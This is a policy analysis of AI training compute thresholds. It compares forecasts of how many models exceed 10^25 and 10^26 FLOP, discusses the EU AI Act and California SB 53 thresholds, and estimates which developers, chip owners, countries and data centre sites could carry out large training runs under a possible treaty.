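In mid-2025, the forecasts looked accurate. The midpoint between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list had 33, or 25 excluding those without a compute figure. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the mid-2025 forecast was three or four, and the list had two.

By late 2026, the number of models known to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP had risen to only three. Kumar and Manning had projected 24 by the end of the year, with an interval starting at 12, and Epoch AI's conservative scenario was about ten. No comparable total exists for 10^25 FLOP.

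Part of the gap may be real. According to Transformer, companies were reportedly getting too little benefit from ever larger base models to keep scaling them at the same pace, and GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people when it was released in February 2025, added to doubts about scaling. GPT-5, whose base model probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's, fits that account. Both forecasts assume that base models will keep growing as they did before.

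A chip shortage cannot explain the gap, because 24 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP would use about 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the world's stock.

Missing disclosure probably explains more of the gap. The known count fell behind the forecasts after mid-2025, just when compute estimates for the leading developers were becoming scarce. A model without an estimate is not counted as above 10^26 FLOP, however large it is. Nine uncounted runs above that threshold since mid-2025, spread across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors, would raise the total to the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval.

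The evidence does not show precisely how much each of the two explanations contributes. A count of three is best read as a minimum. Treaty negotiators have no reason to conclude from it that growth has stopped, though the forecasts do not prove that two dozen such models already exist.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Both forecasts predict that the number of models above a fixed threshold will rise by more each year. In Kumar and Manning's medians, 22 new models exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years. In the simplified formula, the largest run's compute grows about fourfold a year. This extends the range above the threshold by a little over half of a tenfold band, and each band holds about 15 models. Every year therefore brings eight or nine more new models than the year before, so the total grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially.

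A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far moves up with the frontier, so there is always one band above it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year in that band from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals from about 6 to 35. The formula gives the same answer, 2.3 ÷ 0.16, or about 15, and for this threshold the result does not depend on total compute. The count stays level because Kumar and Manning use the same range for the largest model's share of compute in all four years. It would rise if frontier training became less concentrated.

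Past counts were less steady, with 7 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI's median scenario also has a similar count growing by 11% a year.

A steady number of models is convenient for a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But according to Erben and colleagues, a relative threshold makes it hard for developers to plan and gives the leading companies a reason to reveal or conceal large runs to move the threshold. It also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which is now in doubt. If the threshold is a tenth of the compute of Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, it is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If another developer has secretly carried out a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold should be six times higher.

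Kumar and Manning note that whether a fixed or a relative threshold is better depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. The treaty proposals described earlier set fixed limits because they are meant to stop models from becoming more powerful. A relative limit would not do that while anyone was free to train a larger model, since each new largest run would raise the limit for everyone. If a treaty did stop the largest run from growing, a relative limit would stop rising too and would have the same effect as a fixed one.

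### The dispute over the EU's threshold

The European Union already has to decide how to handle a fixed threshold that more and more models exceed. Its AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" unless shown otherwise. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A recital in the Act calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it.

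*EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that France had asked for the threshold to be updated before the rules began to apply in August 2025. By July, Germany had joined the push for a higher threshold, and both governments wanted to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the European Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and the rules were due to become enforceable in August. Amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's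 *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

The main argument for raising the threshold is that regulators can examine only so many models thoroughly. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP for this reason, and because the present threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would review it twice a year. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, make a similar argument. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter, and they warn that hundreds of models may pass the present threshold within a few years.

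That argument goes from the number of providers to the number of models, but the two need not grow together. Fifteen providers could produce hundreds of models between them. More models would give a regulator more evaluations to read, but the rules might not reach many more companies. The forecasts also differ from the number of models the Act would cover. Kumar and Manning point out that models available only in China would be exempt, while companies that substantially modify someone else's model might add to the total.

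One argument against simply raising the threshold is that algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this is a reason to lower it. LawAI similarly warns, in discussing proposed rules in California, that better algorithms, distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) and extra computation when a model answers could make models below a threshold dangerous enough to regulate.

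The known estimates suggest that this is a practical problem for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The code's drafters name OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 among the most advanced models, which the rules are meant to cover. But o3 has no compute estimate, and Claude Opus 4 may be below 10^26. GPT-5's base model is probably below 10^26 too, although the Act counts all the compute used in training, and later rounds of training could bring the total above the threshold. Raising the threshold tenfold might therefore exempt some models that nearly everyone agrees should be covered.

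The EU can accept some errors on either side of its threshold because it has ways to correct them. Its AI Office can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the code's drafters want a quick and reliable procedure for providers to contest the label when a model is above it. Mistakes would be harder to correct under a treaty that bans training above a fixed limit, because nobody can test a model that was never trained.

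## Which firms and states train at this scale

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers based in four countries. The developers' home countries matter because a treaty binds states, which regulate the firms on their territory.

| Country | Developers (number of models) | Total models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Meta (2), xAI (2), Inflection (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
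| China | Z.ai (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. Inflection, Huawei and Aramco have no model with an estimate above 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If all three were below the threshold, nine developers in three countries would remain. Counting only the high-precision estimates would leave seven developers but exclude OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which almost certainly belong on the list. The list is cumulative, so it includes developers that have since stopped training large models.

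The country labels involve some judgement too. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, but Epoch AI lists it as American. Counting it as British would bring the number of countries to five.

Training is more widely spread at lower thresholds. In 2025 Epoch AI attributed over half of known large-scale models, a category that starts at about 10^23 FLOP, to the United States and a quarter to China. The European Union had 45 models and the United Kingdom 41. The two leading countries are further ahead in compute than in number of models. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the compute estimates for notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. It can include only models that have an estimate, so it probably understates the American share.

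### New developers since mid-2025

The developers that have joined the list since then, or may have, are all Chinese. A later Epoch AI table, with models released up to June 2026, gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which makes Alibaba the thirteenth developer. The same table lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. Epoch AI labels that figure "Likely", which means it could be off by a factor of ten, so DeepSeek could easily be on either side of the threshold.

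Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has probably crossed the line as well. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to the model summary in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Its predecessor used 32 billion and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as the Kimi Team reported in *Kimi K2* (2025). If Moonshot had trained K3 on the same amount of data, the formula of six operations per parameter per token would give

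6 × 104 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Slightly more data, about 16 trillion tokens, would take K3 past 10^25. Moonshot very likely used more data than that, because Epoch AI's compute estimate for an intermediate version, Kimi K2.5, is about twice what the formula gives for K2.

A fourth candidate is Kuaishou, whose video generator Kling is among the 22 models that Epoch AI could not confidently rule out in mid-2025.

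Mistral was already on the list, and its newer work does not suggest that it is catching up with the leaders. LLM Stats, a website that compiles model specifications, reports that Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, so under the assumptions used earlier, 3,000 of them would perform about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from 2024, used twice as much compute.

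The best estimate for 2026 is therefore 14 or 15 developers above 10^25 FLOP, still in four countries. The newcomers would give China more companies to supervise but would not add a government to the negotiations.

### Developers above 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's later table also changes which developers are known to have passed 10^26 FLOP. It lists GPT-4.5 at an estimated 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, six times the figure on the mid-2025 list, and has no estimate for Claude Opus 4. Three models still have estimates above the threshold, but they are now Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Their developers are xAI and OpenAI, both American, instead of xAI and possibly Anthropic.

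Google and Anthropic probably train at this scale too. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 may have used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The multiple is a guess from the models' apparent size, but it fits the amount of hardware the two companies had.

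There is no comparable evidence for a Chinese developer. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times as many as K2 used. Yet K3 performs close to the best American models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second to Claude Fable 5 on another. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

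All known training runs at the scale of 10^26 FLOP come from a single country, but developers elsewhere can also build competitive models. A treaty with a limit at that scale might therefore have stopped none of the Chinese models released so far, including one near the frontier.

### How much compute the leading developers use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. The table's last column divides each median estimate by 29,000, the number of H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI.

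| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 60 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 55 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 41 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 34 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 21 |

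The estimate for OpenAI is among the better supported. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this figure into a number of chips, using the power consumption of each type of Nvidia chip and the mix Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the total from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the power-based estimate.

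The figure for Anthropic depends on a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it, which could explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of around a million H100-equivalents is plausible. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI research, advertising and cloud customers.

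Despite this uncertainty, all five can train at 10^26 FLOP. Even the lowest figure in the table, 551,000, is 19 times what such a run needs. But the last column greatly overstates how many runs they could do in practice. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, which leaves roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development. Most of that probably went to experiments, as it did in 2024. Still, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take only about 3% of the research and development compute for 100 days.

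A developer can be capable of a training run long before a run of that size becomes public. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and could have started a 10^26 run then with 28% of them. The first known run of that size, for Grok 3, became public in February 2025. The developer with the most compute also doesn't necessarily train the largest model. SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but it is responsible for the largest known run.

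### Who else could do it

The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 40% of the world's total of more than 15 million. The rest could support about 300 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Far fewer than 300 other actors could carry out such a run, because a few large companies own most of these chips. Cloud companies have enough hardware for one whether or not they train their own models, and their customers can rent it.

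Mistral may be able to train at a scale it has not yet tried. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, an entry in an unsigned directory of European companies, says that Mistral expected to open a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in the second quarter of 2026. At the conversion rate Epoch AI uses for the closely related GB200, that is about 35,000 H100-equivalents. If the site opened as planned, France has since had a developer capable of a 10^26 FLOP training run, although no French model is known to have used close to that much compute.

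Many companies and most governments could afford the chip time for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 per hour for each H100-equivalent in 2024. At those prices, the chip time would cost between $104 million and $174 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost a tenth as much.

One successful run is only part of the cost, however. If a newcomer spent less than half of its research compute budget on the final run, as the developers in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* did, it would spend at least $200 million to $350 million in total, before salaries.

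Developers can rent chips instead of owning them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached the frontier with almost none of their own. But a newcomer has to find a cloud company with enough chips free at the same time. OpenAI reportedly uses long-term contracts, which make chips unavailable to other developers for years. Ideally, the chips are all at one site, because splitting a run across several data centres makes it less efficient, according to Transformer. Developers also need chips to serve their customers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 because it was short of compute.

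Experienced staff are harder to get than compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said, "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers need many experiments to get the algorithms right before they commit to a long run. Grok 4 may be an example of compute outpacing expertise. Transformer reports that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but that it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

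This obstacle matters less for a treaty than for a company, because a government that spends $150 million on a mediocre model has still carried out a forbidden run. Expertise also spreads. Moonshot published a 47-page report on K3 and some of the software behind it, so the next developer can skip some of the work.

Data can also limit the size of a run. A developer with only K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times as many as K3 has. Such a model would be slow and expensive to use. Developers can reuse data or generate more with other models, but both take work and neither fully makes up for a shortage of new text.

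For Chinese developers the main obstacle is American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, though some chips still get through. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the largest known data centre at $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price $3 billion would buy about 60,000, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. This estimate could be too high, because smugglers charge more, or too low, because the $50,000 also covers buildings and power equipment.

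Given these obstacles, perhaps 10 to 20 organisations could train a model at 10^26 FLOP, but only two have a known run at that scale. The capable organisations include the five developers in the table, several cloud companies, probably some of the largest Chinese firms, and possibly Mistral. The range is a rough judgement because no source counts such organisations, and it excludes governments that could rent or buy the chips but have shown no sign of wanting to.

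### Rising costs at the frontier

Published training costs differ widely because they measure different things. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI's 2025 figure for the most advanced models is hundreds of millions. This figure includes only the share of the hardware's working life used up in training, and Epoch AI found that it was growing 2.4-fold a year. Buying the hardware outright for the largest run at the start of 2025 cost about $3 billion. A company that rents hardware pays roughly for the share it uses, while whoever builds the data centre must raise the full purchase price.

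If spending on the most advanced models keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it will rise 80-fold in five years, from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Few companies can raise money that fast, so some of today's leading developers will probably fall behind.

The leading group could shrink while the number of developers above a fixed compute threshold grows. A company that can no longer afford the largest training run can still afford one of 10^26 FLOP, and so can more companies as chips improve. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, one or two developers remain at the top, but 61 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

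Whether the leading group will shrink is much less certain. In that scenario, the cause is disappointing progress rather than high costs themselves, and the figure of three models a year near the frontier is the historical median. In Epoch AI's median scenario this number grows, although Epoch AI describes the underlying trend as weak. Mistral's recent models fit the idea that smaller developers are dropping out, but Moonshot's suggest that a company with far less money can stay close to the leaders in performance. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows whichever company is more typical.

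### Official notifications and registers

Developers know how much compute they used, so legally requiring them to report it would settle many of the doubtful cases. The EU comes closest to requiring this. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission if its model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives an email address for these notifications. If companies reported every such model, their own answers would replace the speculative entries on Epoch AI's list, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

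The public may learn less. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and confidential business information, but a list of names without compute figures could meet this requirement. The Commission's page on the obligations explains how to notify the Commission but does not include a list of models.

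In August 2025, the Commission published a list of the companies that had signed its voluntary code of practice, as IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) reports. The list is a poor substitute for a register because a company can sign the code without having a model above the threshold, or have such a model and decline to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). If the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 thus covers runs still in progress, which the EU's public list would probably not show.

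California's SB 53 does not create a register of training runs. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, giving the release date, intended uses and kinds of output, but the report does not have to include training compute. The summaries of serious safety incidents that the state will publish from 2027 will be anonymous, so they cannot help anyone count developers.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* compares SB 53 with the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025. That version required developers to publish a safety policy if they had spent more than $5 million on training one model and more than $100 million on training all their models. The published policies would show which companies had spent that much, but not how many large runs each had carried out.

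Brookings mentions that China requires algorithm registration and security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion. These rules select models by their influence on the public, so they would miss a large model that a laboratory or an army kept to itself.

### How many developers SB 53 covers

Estimates of how many companies SB 53 affects differ by a factor of up to four. A version before the legislature in 2025 had a lower revenue requirement of $100 million, and OpenAI and xAI were the only developers then publicly known to meet both tests. Brookings says about five to eight companies fall under the final law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The final law's higher revenue requirement cannot explain the larger number, because raising the requirement can only remove companies.

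Brookings also says that no current model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Both claims conflict with Epoch AI's estimates, which put GPT-4 (released in 2023) within a factor of five of 10^26 FLOP and Grok 3 (early 2025) above it. The claims also conflict with Brookings' own count, because the law would not yet cover anyone if no model met the threshold.

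Brookings probably counted companies with enough revenue to be covered and treated revenue as a separate criterion for coverage. National Law Review describes revenue as relevant only for companies that have already trained or begun training a model above 10^26. So the figure of two is a count of developers with a publicly known run, while the figure of five to eight is closer to a count of companies capable of one. Microsoft, for example, has ample hardware, but Epoch AI lists no Microsoft model above even 10^25.

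The number of companies SB 53 covers is probably between the two figures, because Google and Anthropic have likely passed the threshold without saying so. The law may eventually reveal this indirectly. It requires large frontier developers to publish a risk plan, so a company that says it is publishing one to comply with SB 53 has in effect confirmed that it has started or finished a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

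## Who owns the chips and where they are

Most frontier developers rent their chips, so a government can also enforce a limit on training through the chips' owners. Five American companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so the US government has jurisdiction over the owners of most of it. Nobody has a full list of the other owners, whose chips could together support about 200 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

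### From chip sales to owners

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI starts from the chipmakers' sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates sales of the main AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design or sell. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installation takes months, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running by then.

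Epoch AI then divides the chips among buyers. Google's own chips (TPUs) are easy to assign because Google retained ownership of them all until the end of 2025, though it rented some out through its cloud business. Amazon did the same with its Trainium chips. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it has many customers and does not publish what each one buys.

Nvidia told investors that about half of its data-centre revenue came from large cloud companies for most of 2025. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to split that revenue among the companies and checks the result against their capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta, which is not a cloud company, accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was investing more in AI. Epoch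 AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

A company's share of Nvidia's revenue slightly understates its share of the chips, because the biggest buyers pay less. If they account for a fraction h of sales and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at about one half and a discount of 5–10%, the correction is only 3–6%, much less than the uncertainty in the shares themselves.

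CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, publishes enough for a more direct estimate. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips added from the increase in power, based on the models Nvidia was selling at the time. It estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation. At typical rental prices, the installed chips would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

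Even after these steps, Epoch AI cannot assign roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power to owners. Dozens of small cloud companies may hold most of it, and the rest belongs to other businesses and research laboratories. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates that Nvidia supplied about 60% of new AI compute in 2023 and 2024. If that share also applies to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the unassigned quarter is about 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 100 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

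### The five largest owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the compute Epoch AI tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those were TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners, although this figure excludes smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

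Google's lead depends partly on how chips are counted. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch considers the conversion most accurate for training, the use that matters most for a treaty.

Epoch AI also defines ownership informally, assigning chips to the company that appears to control them, even if outside investors own part of the data centre, as they do at some of xAI's sites. Inspectors would care more about who controls the chips than about who has legal title, though this definition would be a poor basis for valuing a company.

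### Owners and users

The five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by the estimates in the previous section. That is 38% of the world's running chips if 16 million were in operation and about half if only 12 million were. Epoch AI thinks the share was probably under half. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google and Meta also use many chips to choose the ads and posts people see. Smaller developers and companies running downloadable models probably account for much of the remaining demand.

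A treaty that put duties only on the leading developers would leave out roughly half or more of the world's AI compute. Duties on chip owners would cover more of it, because a cloud company knows which customer has rented 29,000 chips for 100 days. The five largest owners are all American, so the US government alone could impose these duties on 71% of the compute.

The owner of the chips, the customer using them and the data centre housing them can each be in a different country. Epoch AI notes that some Chinese companies reportedly rent American chips outside China, which US export controls still allowed in early 2026. ByteDance, for example, is a customer of Oracle, whose data centres for Chinese customers are reportedly outside China. If ByteDance carried out a training run forbidden by the treaty at an Oracle site in Malaysia, China would have authority over the developer, the United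 States over the owner of the chips and Malaysia over the building. Unless the treaty said which government had to act, each could leave it to the others.

### Which countries have the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which draws on a dataset of individual machines, puts the United States' share of AI supercomputing at 75%, with China second. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be leading supercomputing countries, have only marginal shares. Companies owned 40% of the capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, because the performance of their leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public systems. Most governments that signed a treaty would own few of the chips themselves, so they would have to enforce it on private hardware.

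Datasets of this kind probably understate China's share. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. It left China out of its chart of clusters planned up to 2030 for lack of information.

Customs records can be used to estimate each country's share of AI compute without finding each machine. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is close to the one in the supercomputer dataset, which uses a quite different method.

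China's share is about twice the 5% that Chinese companies are known to own. Smuggling can explain most of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to China's official total of just over a million gives about 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Even 290,000 would be enough for ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors who relied on official sales records would start with a seriously incomplete inventory.

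### Finding and measuring large sites

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The generators pollute the air, so owners normally need air-quality permits, which list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Those figures suggest how much power the owner plans to use.

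The cooling units are a guide to the power that the computers already draw, because nearly all of that power turns into heat:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Epoch AI then converts a site's power into a number of chips, based on which chips its owner was buying at the time.

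Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some errors are larger. When it misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computer power. The table shows the five with the most compute. The last column again uses an assumed 29,000 H100-equivalents for each 100-day run.

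| Site | Owner | Computer power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 51 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 35 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 28 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 27 |

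Colossus 2 now has about twice the compute of the largest site Epoch AI knew of in September. Such a jump can come from newly installed chips or from a revised estimate.

Epoch AI does not publish a count of sites large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but its power figures allow an estimate. At CoreWeave's average of 1,472 watts per H100, including the rest of the server, the 29,000 H100s for such a run need about 43 megawatts. The 99 listed sites average 159 megawatts, and the smallest are under 50, so most are probably large enough, although some are still under construction. The published totals alone show only that at least 18 are large enough. The five largest sites and 13 others of nearly the same size could account for about 80% of the power, leaving each of the other 81 with less than 43 megawatts.

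The worldwide number is higher. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 45% of global AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The list generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and misses many smaller ones. If the listed sites have as many chips per megawatt as Abilene had in March 2026, they hold about 14 million H100-equivalents, out of about 30 million worldwide. The remaining chips could fill at most about 570 more sites of the minimum size, but many of those chips are in smaller facilities, so the total number of sites that could host such a run is probably in the low hundreds.

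The number of host countries is even less certain. The United States, China, Malaysia, Britain, Germany and Japan all have large AI data centres or supercomputers. Epoch AI also cites Nvidia's statement that Canada, France, the Netherlands and Singapore are among the main locations of customers for nationally backed computing projects. That makes about ten countries, but the true number is likely to be much higher, because a country with only a few hundred advanced chips would not stand out in any of these datasets.

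### Concentration along the supply chain

The supply of AI compute is most concentrated where companies make the chips and least concentrated where the finished chips end up. The table combines estimates from different years, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Stage | Largest share | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | – |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 60% | Micron and Samsung are the other main suppliers |
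| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, about 60% | Five designers supply nearly all |
| Owning chips | Google, about 25% | Five companies own 71% |
| Using chips | OpenAI, 10–15% | Five developers probably use under half |
| Housing chips | Colossus 2, about 5% | 99 sites house about 45% |

The accounts of five companies would cover most of the finished chips, but inspectors who visited all 99 listed sites would probably see less than half of the world's AI compute.

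Counting chips as they leave the factory would be the simplest check, since few factories make them. But it would miss the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold by the end of 2025, as well as chips that Huawei makes in China without TSMC.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, a gap it expects to narrow to 11 times by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

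China is far behind in total compute by these comparisons, but absolute numbers matter for a treaty. If Nvidia kept its 60% share of new compute, it sold roughly 8 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Four per cent of that is 320,000, enough for 11 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Monitoring TSMC without Chinese cooperation would therefore leave a gap from the start.

Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory because Nvidia often sells them through server assemblers and distributors. Epoch AI finds that most smuggled chips appear to have passed through assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Sales to the five largest owners are much easier to follow, and Epoch AI assumes that none of their chips were diverted.

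A campus like Colossus 2 is impossible to hide from a satellite, but Amazon's standard data centres are harder to identify because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, and they can hold tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI. Satellite images also do not show who is using a site. Outsiders often know that a cloud company has a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic but not which buildings it covers.

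Existing trackers would give inspectors a good but incomplete list of places to visit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public methodology does not explain in detail how to analyse satellite images. The research firm SemiAnalysis offers a rival tracker only to paying customers.

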